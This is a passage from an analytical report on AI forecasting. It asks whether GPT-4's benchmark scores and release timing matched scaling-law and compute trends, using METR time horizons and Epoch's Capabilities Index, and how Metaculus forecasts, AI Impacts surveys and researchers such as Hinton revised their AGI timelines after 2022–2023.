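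The reader's measure is better for judging how useful a model is, since someone who relies on its answers cares how many need correcting. For judging a forecast, it also helps to compare the predicted gain with the actual one. McAleese correctly predicted that GPT-4 would beat the previous record of 75.2 percent, but he expected a gain of 4.2 points, well under half the actual gain of 11.2.

Nearly all of this error could have come from the compute estimate. DeepMind's results suggest that the best model for roughly 2 × 10^25 operations has about 280 billion parameters and is trained on 11 trillion tokens. McAleese's formula gives a loss of about 1.83 for those numbers, which his straight line converts to an MMLU score of about 87 percent, almost exactly GPT-4's score.

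The close match is partly luck. The line is fitted to five models, and without the smallest it would give about 93 percent. GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, but they scored 43.9 and 60.0 percent on MMLU, a gap as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A straight line can't continue for long either, because it reaches 100 percent at a loss of 1.77 and gives 116 percent for a perfect model. Given the right compute figure, the method would have predicted a score around 90 percent, give or take several points. That is precise enough to say that GPT-4's MMLU result was no great surprise for a model of its scale, but too rough to detect a modest improvement in OpenAI's methods.

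In March 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could have made this correction with any confidence, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a high score came from four times the expected compute or from a better way of using the expected amount.

### How predictable benchmarks are in general

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who had extrapolated GPT-3's benchmark results in 2020, checked GPT-4 against an updated version of his graphs in 2023. His method resembled McAleese's, but instead of a straight line he used S-shaped curves, in which scores start near random guessing, rise steeply, and level off near the maximum. He fitted the curves to the smaller and larger versions of GPT-3 and to PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and used Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute to place it on the graphs.

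OpenAI had published GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks that Finnveden used.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4's score | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | School science questions | 96.3% | Above |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 95.3% | On trend |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.5% | Below |
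| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 80.9 | Below |

On average, GPT-4 was right on the trend. Finnveden had expected it to be a little above, because better algorithms and extra tuning should have given OpenAI more performance for the same compute than older models had, so he read the result as perhaps slightly disappointing. He also called the extrapolation very noisy. It covered only four benchmarks, and models were already close to the maximum score on most of them, which left little room for GPT-4 to score far above the trend.

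GPT-4 was on trend only relative to what people knew by 2022. Finnveden's original graphs used an older OpenAI scaling law, under which larger models trained on less data made the best use of compute. When he switched to DeepMind's scaling law, the same GPT-3 and PaLM results implied faster progress. Someone who had extrapolated from GPT-3 in 2020 and never updated the method would have been more surprised by GPT-4 than Finnveden was.

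Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the approach on far more data, covering 36 model sizes from 11 recent architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch hid the strongest models' results, fitted S-curves to the weaker models' results, and measured the prediction error. For overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, the error averaged 6 percentage points when predicting across one order of magnitude of compute. It grew gradually when predicting across larger gaps in compute.

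By that standard McAleese's seven-point miss was ordinary, even though his compute estimate was far off. An error of 6 points is also much smaller than the 16-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MMLU. A forecaster using the method could not have predicted the exact score but could have expected a large gain.

Single tasks were harder to predict than overall scores, because in an average a task that improves late partly cancels one that improves early. Predictions for more than half the tasks had errors below 10 percent, but some were much further off, particularly for multiple-choice tasks. The method also needs the weaker models to have made some progress, because if every existing model scores close to chance, the curve could start to rise at almost any point.

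### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. Adding and multiplying large numbers were among the standard examples. If many important abilities appear this way, the smooth trends in loss are a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do, and forecasters should take the possibility of a jump to AGI more seriously.

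Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to get ten steps right in a row, and credit depends on the whole answer. As its accuracy on each step rises steadily, its score behaves very differently:

| Accuracy on each step | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

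The underlying skill improves smoothly, but scores based only on final answers show almost no improvement and then a sudden rise. OpenAI avoided much of this problem on HumanEval by using logarithms, which make the improvement from 0.1 to 2.8 percent visible.

The reply explains why some jumps are easier to predict than they look, but those jumps still matter. A company that needs ten correct steps gets almost no use from a model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time, but a great deal from one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time. AI can therefore become useful to the company abruptly, even if a better measure would have shown the change coming.

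In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) suggested that another cause was the small number of models in earlier studies. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve looks like a step. They compared 77 public models from 21 families on eight ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. Three underlying quantities accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in scores, and one of them, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent. Within each family, this ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

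Ruan and colleagues then used these quantities to predict performance on four tasks from the list of supposedly emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted S-curves to weaker models and tested the curves on stronger ones. For the two language tasks, they used 47 models trained with no more compute than the smaller Llama 2, a public model from Meta, for fitting and the other 30 for testing. The predictions were accurate even though many of the weaker models did little better than chance. Predictions from raw compute were much worse, because some model families perform far better than others at the same compute. The team also published its curves in advance, and they stayed accurate for 20 models released over the following months.

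The same approach accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They fitted the curves to weaker models, all below GPT-3.5, that scored more than 10 points lower than GPT-4. Programming ability mattered most for the prediction.

The method needed GPT-4's own scores on MMLU, HumanEval and other ordinary benchmarks as inputs, so no one could have used it to forecast GPT-4's performance from smaller models before OpenAI had trained GPT-4. It shows that GPT-4's scores as an agent added little information for someone who already knew its scores on the standard tests. An observer in March 2023 therefore had a reason to treat the many impressive results as one observation of a generally stronger model instead of counting each as separate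 evidence. The result also suggests that ordinary test scores have some value for predicting performance on other kinds of tasks, although agent benchmarks are still very different from a job.

These relationships hold best among models of the same general kind. When Epoch AI estimated the compute of more recent models from their benchmark scores, it left out reasoning models such as o1 because the extra compute they use while answering may change the relationship. In the Blocksworld tests, for example, no extrapolation from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o would have predicted that o1-preview could solve half of the disguised problems. Even for the non-reasoning models in its list, Epoch's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

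### Whether people expected that much compute by 2023

Every figure for GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate. Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations from the hardware and the length of the training run, and marks the figure as low-precision. The estimate doesn't depend on benchmark scores, so Finnveden could use it to test whether those scores were on trend without circular reasoning.

The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported details from SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry. They describe about 1.8 trillion parameters, 13 trillion training tokens and a training cost of about $63 million. The parameters form 16 groups, called experts, of about 111 billion each, and the model uses only two of them for any one token. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. Counting only the two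 active experts,

6 × (222 × 10^9) × (13 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

which is close to Epoch's figure. The two may not be independent, since Epoch's estimate must also rest partly on unofficial information, and OpenAI has not confirmed the leak.

If Epoch is right, GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. McAleese expected 18 times as much. His quartiles, 3.2 × 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, imply that Epoch's figure lies at about the 95th percentile of his distribution. He probably assumed too few processors. One commenter noted that Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 of them by May 2020, and another thought that more than 15,000 was entirely possible.

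Simply extrapolating the growth in training compute would have done better. When Barnett reviewed his bet, he cited a trend of training compute doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year. Between GPT-3's appearance in May 2020 and GPT-4's release, compute would have grown by a factor of about 48 at that rate, to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. AXRP's *37* (2024), a podcast interview with Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, cites a later estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year, and the upper end would give 2.8 × 10^25. Epoch's figure for GPT-4 lies between the two. The later estimate includes data from after GPT-4, but the earlier one was publicly available at the time. McAleese had looked at the same kind of graph and thought that growth was slowing.

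Forecasts of spending differed even more. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. They stopped revising their forecasts two months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run at $40 million in hardware and energy, so it had probably passed their forecast for 2024 before they submitted it. Cotra's model had assumed a $1 billion run by 2025, which was consistent with GPT-4 only if spending rose very quickly afterwards. If spending grew 2.4 times a year, the rate found in the same study, a run would cost $1 billion in about 2026.

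How surprising GPT-4's scale was depended on the forecaster. Someone who had followed the compute trend should have found it unremarkable, while the superforecasters should have concluded that companies were spending much faster than they had thought, which brings a compute-based AGI date closer. McAleese's underestimate, a factor of nearly four, equals a little under a year of compute growth at the usual rate.

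Better algorithms also improve models, so forecasters often use "effective compute", which multiplies the actual compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Sevilla told AXRP that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. Sevilla's example was the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700 in 2024 and estimated that the original had cost about $100,000 in 2019. GPT-4's scores reflected growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency, and OpenAI published nothing that would have let outsiders separate the two.

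### What loss would be enough for AGI?

Even a perfect forecast of the next model's loss would not be enough to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows which loss corresponds to AGI. The predicted date depends very heavily on which loss is assumed.

Soon after GPT-3's release, a forecaster on LessWrong tried to estimate when language models would predict text as well as people do. He used OpenAI's scaling law of the time,

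L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is compute in units of about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. He assumed that human performance was at about half of that, 0.86, and found that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach it. If the human level were 1.2 instead, the same formula would require only about 2,100 times GPT-3's compute. Moving the threshold by a third of a unit changes the requirement a thousandfold, or between four and five years of growth at the recent rate. The accuracy of the scaling law doesn't help to choose between the thresholds, and a system that predicts text as well as a person might still be unable to do the person's job.

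Benchmarks connect loss to something people recognise, but matching people on a benchmark is not the same as AGI. On McAleese's straight line, a model reaches the score of human experts on MMLU, 89.8 percent, at a loss of about 1.82, which takes roughly twice GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's study similarly suggested that models would pass the human level on BIG-Bench at around 6 × 10^25 operations, with a 90 percent chance of it by 5 × 10^26. Epoch's list of large models now includes two in that range, GPT-4.5 at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, but neither could do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people.

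In 2020, Finnveden had tried to connect the benchmarks to Cotra's forecast. His curves approached the maximum score at roughly 10^15 parameters, close to her model's median for the size of a transformative system. Cotra's 80 percent range ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters, so a great many estimates would have agreed with her forecast about as well. One reader nevertheless took the agreement as a sign that both numbers were in the right range. Finnveden guessed that a language model that beat all the benchmarks would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

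A language-processing researcher who commented on his analysis doubted that benchmark trends could indicate the arrival of transformative AI at all. His example was the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences that linguists had marked up to show grammatical structure. Many researchers had hoped that a program able to reproduce the markup would be a foundation for understanding language. Programs' error rates eventually fell below the estimated rate for the human annotators, but the programs had learned only to produce the markup, and nobody knew how to get from the markup to the meaning of a sentence.

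## Whether GPT-4 came ahead of or behind the trend

Extrapolation by compute suggests that GPT-4 performed about as well as a model of its size should. But AGI forecasts are about dates, and this doesn't show whether such a model arrived early or late. Within days of the release, some readers argued that GPT-4 had come late and was evidence of slower progress.

### The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4

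In a comment under Robert_AIZI's summary, hold_my_fish roughly estimated that progress had slowed to 33 percent of its earlier pace, assuming that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2. At a constant pace, the later improvement should have been about three times as large, because GPT-4 came three years after GPT-3, while GPT-3 came one year after GPT-2. Barnett had estimated in December 2022 that the two improvements would be about equal, and hold_my_fish's own impression was that the later one was equal or smaller.

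The 33 percent figure depends on counting in whole years. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published the GPT-3 paper 15 months later, in May 2020. GPT-4 followed after almost 34 months, which would make progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 46 percent as fast as from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 until November 2019, and counting from then gives only 20 percent.

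Gwern judged GPT-4 against the time and effort behind it, and thought it looked like the sequel one might have predicted in May 2020. He inferred that OpenAI had trained the model for about six months, starting around February 2022. By then he would have expected a more ambitious design, given how many strong researchers OpenAI employed and how much other laboratories had published. He wondered whether OpenAI was hiding a major advance or had lost time on a failed attempt at a mixture-of-experts model. If the later leak is right, GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so OpenAI did get that design to work.

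In mid-2022, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that scaling was still working ("the curves have not bent"), and GPT-4 fitted that view. People had some reason to move their AGI forecasts later if they had expected a breakthrough as well as a larger model, but not if they had expected only the larger model.

Gwern and other commenters offered explanations for the delay. One suggested the pandemic, but admitted that programming was among the jobs it affected least. The pandemic is also a weak explanation for OpenAI's delay because other laboratories produced a great deal of research in the same years. Gwern thought that until mid-2021 OpenAI had been busy turning GPT-3 into a product and had no serious competition. The first rival that developers could pay to use, Jurassic-1, appeared in July 2021, and he had never heard anyone call it noticeably better than GPT-3. He did not think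 this explained why training began only in 2022. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had to build a new supercomputer and the software to use it efficiently, which agrees with OpenAI's account of GPT-3.5 as a test run for that system.

These explanations matter because a delay with a temporary cause is a poor guide to the next few years. If OpenAI waited because nobody was chasing it, and ChatGPT's success had just changed that, the gap between models is weak evidence of how hard the next improvement will be. The commenter who mentioned the supercomputer expected a new version about every year from then on. GPT-5 took another 29 months, but OpenAI released several much better models in between under other names, so the gap between numbered versions, long or short, is not a reliable measure of progress.

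### Speed depends on the measure

The best reply to the slowdown argument was that it requires choosing a measure of improvement. hold_my_fish agreed that any choice is partly subjective, and said that someone who cared about the bar exam could justifiably see an acceleration. Even when two measures rank every model in the same order, one can show progress speeding up while the other does not.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, answer 50, 80 and 90 percent of questions correctly.

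| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 80% | 90% | Slowing: gains of 30 points, then 10 |
| Wrong answers | 50% | 20% | 10% | Slowing a little: cut by a factor of 2.5, then 2 |
| Correct answers per mistake | 1 | 4 | 9 | Speeding up: gains of 3, then 5 |

One commenter used these scores to argue that the step from 80 to 90 percent was larger than the step from 50 to 80, because it halved the errors. Another replied that the step from 50 to 80 cut errors by more than half. The first commenter accepted the arithmetic but said that a system that fails one time in five needs constant supervision, while one that fails one time in ten starts to be usable for some tasks.

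Robert_AIZI withdrew his claim about speed and said he should have written that progress was continuing without hitting a wall. His critic accepted the revised claim because it depends much less on how progress is measured. A stronger claim requires a scale that covers GPT-2, GPT-4 and the models of 2026. Most tests can't cover that range because early models score near zero or recent ones score near 100 percent. Researchers have built two scales that cover most of the period, but neither existed in March 2023.

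### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as they get longer. The model's time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes.

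In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 6.9. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. One way to place GPT-4 on that trend is to start from a later model and work backwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 713 days after GPT-4, had a horizon of 60 minutes, so the trend value for March 2023 is

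60 / 2^(713/196) ≈ 4.8 minutes

GPT-4's 3.5 minutes is slightly below the trend estimate for March 2023, but the difference is well within the error. That estimate also depends on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result, which has an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Using that range would put the estimate anywhere from 2.6 to 8.5 minutes.

A fairer test compares GPT-4 only with earlier models, since an observer in 2023 could not have known about later ones. METR did not retest the earlier models in 2026, so the comparison has to use its original set of tasks, on which GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-3 about 9 seconds. Epoch AI calculated that this was a 36-fold improvement, which is consistent with the long-term trend. That is just over five doublings in 34 months, or one every 198 days.

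On this measure, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by more than GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-3's was only about four times as long, which is two doublings. Counted from February 2019, the horizon doubled every seven or eight months between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and every six and a half months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so progress did not slow. The seven-to-eight-month figure is very rough, because nearly all of METR's tasks were far too hard for GPT-2. Counting from GPT-2's full release in November 2019 would also again make the earlier period look faster.

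The forward test compares later models with what someone who had trusted the trend in March 2023 would have forecast. The comparison below uses a trend line drawn from GPT-4 and the results of five later models on METR's original tasks, taken from data compiled by Epoch AI.

| Release | Model | Trend from GPT-4 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 minutes | 19 minutes |
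| December 2024 | o1 | 52 minutes | 39 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 80 minutes | 91 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 minutes | 289 minutes |

For more than a year after GPT-4, the horizon of new models barely grew. In April 2024, someone with this data would have had a much better case for a slowdown than anyone had in March 2023, but they would have been wrong. The best models caught up with the trend line about a year later and were well ahead of it by the end of 2025.

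By February 2026 the difference had grown. Starting from GPT-4's revised 3.5 minutes, the trend gives about two and a half hours for that month. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). That is nearly five times the forecast, and even starting from the top of GPT-4's interval would have given less than five hours. The error is smaller when measured by date, because the trend reaches 12 hours in spring 2027, a little over a year after Claude Opus 4.6 did.

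Part of this difference comes from changes in METR's method. In its January 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53, and moved most of its testing to new software. These changes lowered its estimate for GPT-4 by 35 percent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, so GPT-5's estimate went from 25 times GPT-4's to 61 times. METR estimated the doubling time since the start of 2023 at 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. Both are shorter than the long-term 196 days, so progress accelerated on either set of tasks, but the revision made the estimated acceleration larger.

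The 12-hour figure is also much less certain than the 3.5-minute one. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR first estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and later lowered the figure. All the tasks have clear success criteria, which much real work lacks. Human maintainers rejected half of the software repairs that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, according to the same page that gives the 12-hour figure.

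### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks instead of relying on one set of tasks. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so simply averaging their scores would be unfair. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark to relate a model's general capability to its expected score. In a simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

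where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If a were 0.2, a model ten points better would score 88 percent and one ten points worse would score 12. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so an easy test that GPT-4 took and a hard one that GPT-5 took can be on the same scale, provided that enough models in between took both.

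Epoch sets the scale's arbitrary units by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A ten-point gain has the same meaning in the formula anywhere on the scale, but it doesn't necessarily mean the same gain in usefulness.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in the edition that Epoch AI extended to older models. GPT-3.5, which that edition dates to March 2022, scored 118.6. That is a gain of about seven points in a year. Epoch's fitted trend for the best models from December 2021 to April 2024 rises eight points a year, so GPT-4 was about on trend here too. But the 90 percent interval for its score runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so GPT-4 could have been about a year ahead of the trend or a year behind it.

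In a later edition, with data to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of record-setting models without special training in reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4 scored 126.2, three points above the line, or about six months early. However, the line was fitted partly to GPT-4's own score and partly to those of later models, some released two years afterward. Scores rose by only six points a year across these models, so a line through them makes GPT-4, the first of them, look high.

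GPT-4 also led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted little more than three months. Claude 3 Opus took the record from GPT-4 in February 2024, scoring 0.8 points higher in one edition of the index and 0.3 points higher in the other, margins far smaller than the uncertainty in either model's score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in 2026 that the lead had changed hands 17 times since then and that the median lead had lasted about seven weeks.

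A model can hold a long lead because it was far ahead of its time or because later progress was slow. GPT-4 was clearly ahead of its rivals. Meta's largest LLaMA model, released three weeks earlier, scored about 110, and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored about 119 that July. But OpenAI itself did not beat GPT-4's score until April 2024. By Epoch's dates, GPT-3.5 had also held the record for a year before GPT-4, so such a lead was less unusual at the time than it looks now. GPT-4 could have been on trend and still been followed by a pause, because the record moved in large, infrequent steps.

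### What the trend missed

An observer who had both measures in March 2023 would have been right to reject the slowdown argument but wrong to expect the trend to continue smoothly over the next three years. Adding eight points a year to GPT-4's ECI score gives a forecast of about 152 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, and Gemini 3 Pro had already passed 152 the previous November. As with the time horizon, the forecast was too high for 2023 and early 2024 and too low after that.

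The acceleration came with reasoning models, starting with o1-preview in September 2024. Since then the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, testing each on results it had not been fitted to. On three measures, a separate line for reasoning models did best, starting with a jump and rising two to three times as fast. GPT-4's position on either scale gave no sign of that change. Someone in 2023 could have allowed for a new method, but would have needed other evidence to predict when it would come.

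The two scales overlap in what they test, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All three measures that showed faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, though it has just a year of data from before reasoning models. The faster trend may not extend to work that is harder to check. It may not last either, since *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the 2026 revision, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of all compute.

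## How far forecasters, researchers and markets moved

Measures researchers built later place GPT-4 close to the trend, but in the spring of 2023 many people moved their predicted dates for AGI years earlier. Some of these changes were recorded with a date and a number, and the longest such record is on Metaculus, which has run two questions about general AI since 2020.

### Two questions on Metaculus

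Both questions have specific criteria that differ from what most people mean by AGI. A commenter listed those for "weakly general AI" under a forum post by Leong (2023), *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. A single system must be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for conversation programs;
- score at least 90 percent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, such as WinoGrande;
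- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, from images of the exam pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general AI system" has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who try to expose it as a machine. It must also answer expert-level questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a model car from instructions. Neither question's criteria cover nearly all intellectual work, so both targets are easier than AGI as this report defines it, except that the second also requires robotics, which this report's definition does not.

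GPT-4 made progress on the easier list of criteria. It fell just short of the threshold on WinoGrande, and OpenAI reported a score of 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, where 600 would have met the threshold in 2016. A forecaster could reasonably have moved the date for weak AGI forward without thinking differently about AGI. Another commenter asked Leong why anyone still forecast weak AGI after Microsoft's researchers had seen "sparks" of AGI. The answer was that the question resolves on its listed criteria, whatever its title.

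Each reading in the table is the Metaculus community's median. The readings come from Metaculus's pages, copies of those pages stored by Longterm Wiki, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025).

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
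| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| End of 2024 | March 2027 | August 2033 |
| July and August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The large change is in the first two rows. In about a year, forecasters moved their date for the easier event almost 17 years earlier and their date for the harder one about 26 years earlier. On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong reported that the easier event was a little over two years away and the harder one about ten.

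Most of this movement came before GPT-4. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a steep drop in the easier question's date around April 2022, after which neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected it very much. Epoch AI's review gives an October 2022 median of 2039, which almost certainly belongs to the harder question, since the easier one already had a much earlier date. If so, about 18 of the 26 years of movement on the harder question came before ChatGPT's release. The remaining eight or so span October 2022 to spring 2023, when ChatGPT, Microsoft's chatbot and GPT-4 all came out, so GPT-4 alone probably accounts for only a few of them.

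The forecast on a third Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, moved at similar times. Andrews and Farboodi found that the probability climbed steeply from January to June 2022, then again after ChatGPT's release. By autumn 2023 it was consistently above 95 percent, so it had little room to rise in response to later news.

Forecasters who explained the 2022 drop mostly pointed to Google. In April 2022 the company published PaLM, which used much the same technology as GPT-3 with far more computation and performed better as a result. A month later DeepMind described Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. One forecaster whom Alexander quotes concluded from PaLM that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically. Another granted that the results were predictable but said they still removed uncertainty.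 That is a sound reason to change a forecast, though a predictable result should not usually move the date by a decade or more. A third, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, thought the community's earlier forecasts had been far out of line with the field's views and that it was only catching up.

The exact start of the drop is uncertain. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter thought the forecast date for the harder question had moved later through 2021, then started moving earlier in December, before any of the obvious possible causes had appeared. Another thought the data were too noisy to identify the month and suggested that interest in chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps, could have contributed.

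Since spring 2023 both forecast dates have moved later, by more than two and a half years for the easier question and by a year for the harder one. January 2026 has now passed. Forecasters may have overreacted in 2023. They may also have come to doubt that anyone would run every required test on one system, a worry the top-100 forecaster raised in 2022. Developers have little commercial reason to train a chatbot to play Montezuma's Revenge, one of those tests. Disappointment with AI in general is an unlikely explanation, because AI progress sped up on most broad measures over the same period.

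The median also moves for no obvious reason. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the harder question, had a median of July 2032 in August 2025, with half of the probability between November 2027 and December 2041. Six months earlier the median was April 2030, more than three years sooner than the median at the end of 2024. A change of two or three years in this series is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

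Metaculus has a mixed record on AI. Another commenter on Leong's post compared its Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. On 21 yes-or-no questions about AI, the community's forecasts from six months before the answer was known scored 0.240, hardly better than that. Metaculus's own forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, scored 0.119. Twenty-one questions is a small sample, and skill at forecasting six months ahead is weak evidence of skill at forecasting ten years ahead.

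### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers about AI timelines before and after GPT-4's release. In 2016 and in the summer of 2022, it invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. For its October 2023 survey, it widened the invitation to six conferences and journals.

Each survey had two versions of its question about full automation: when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could do the same for every occupation. The last two rows give the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each outcome a 50 percent chance.

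| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | about 740 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure for tasks as 2059, the number in Epoch AI's review, and later gave it as 2060.

The date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in little more than a year. This is good evidence that opinion in the field changed quickly. Alexander found that respondents partly tend to give a date a fixed number of years away, whatever the current year. Between the first two surveys, their dates for individual milestones became later by a median of three years. That habit would have made the 2023 date later, so it does not explain the move to an earlier date.

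The surveys can't show how much of the change came from GPT-4, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their early rivals all appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The surveys also didn't follow the same people. Only 45 of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, and the 2023 survey drew on a wider population. Roughly five in six of the researchers invited in each year didn't answer, and those with strong views about AI may have become more willing to reply once the subject was in the news.

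The two wordings describe nearly the same event, yet their dates differ by 69 years in the 2023 survey and by 104 in the 2022 survey. Many respondents evidently had no settled forecast, and Alexander suggests they produced one on the spot. AI Impacts kept both wordings the same between the surveys and both dates moved earlier, so the wording can't explain the change. But a 13-year shift means less when rephrasing the question changes the answer by several times as much.

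The 2022 answers were also a poor baseline for measuring the later shift. Grace had again asked about 32 specific milestones, and three judges later ruled that ChatGPT had met five of them about three months after the survey closed. The researchers' median forecasts for those five had ranged from four to ten years. They also didn't expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, though the judges agreed that a program called Pluribus had reached that level in 2019. Some respondents may have assumed that a question about something already achieved must mean something harder, but that doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones ChatGPT met, because no AI system had reached them when the survey ran. Part of the later shift therefore corrected forecasts that had put milestones years later than the systems of 2022 reached them.

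### Hinton, Bengio and three forecasters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both said in 2023 that they had changed their minds. In a CBS interview broadcast on 25 March, Hinton said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. On 1 May, when he announced his departure from Google in the *New York Times*, he gave his old estimate as 30 to 50 years or even longer. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now expected 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

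He gave different accounts of his old estimate in two interviews five weeks apart. The size of the change depends on that starting point, so his recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded at the time. If he had expected 20 to 50 years, his new range overlapped with the old one at its edge, but if he had expected 30 or more, the two don't overlap.

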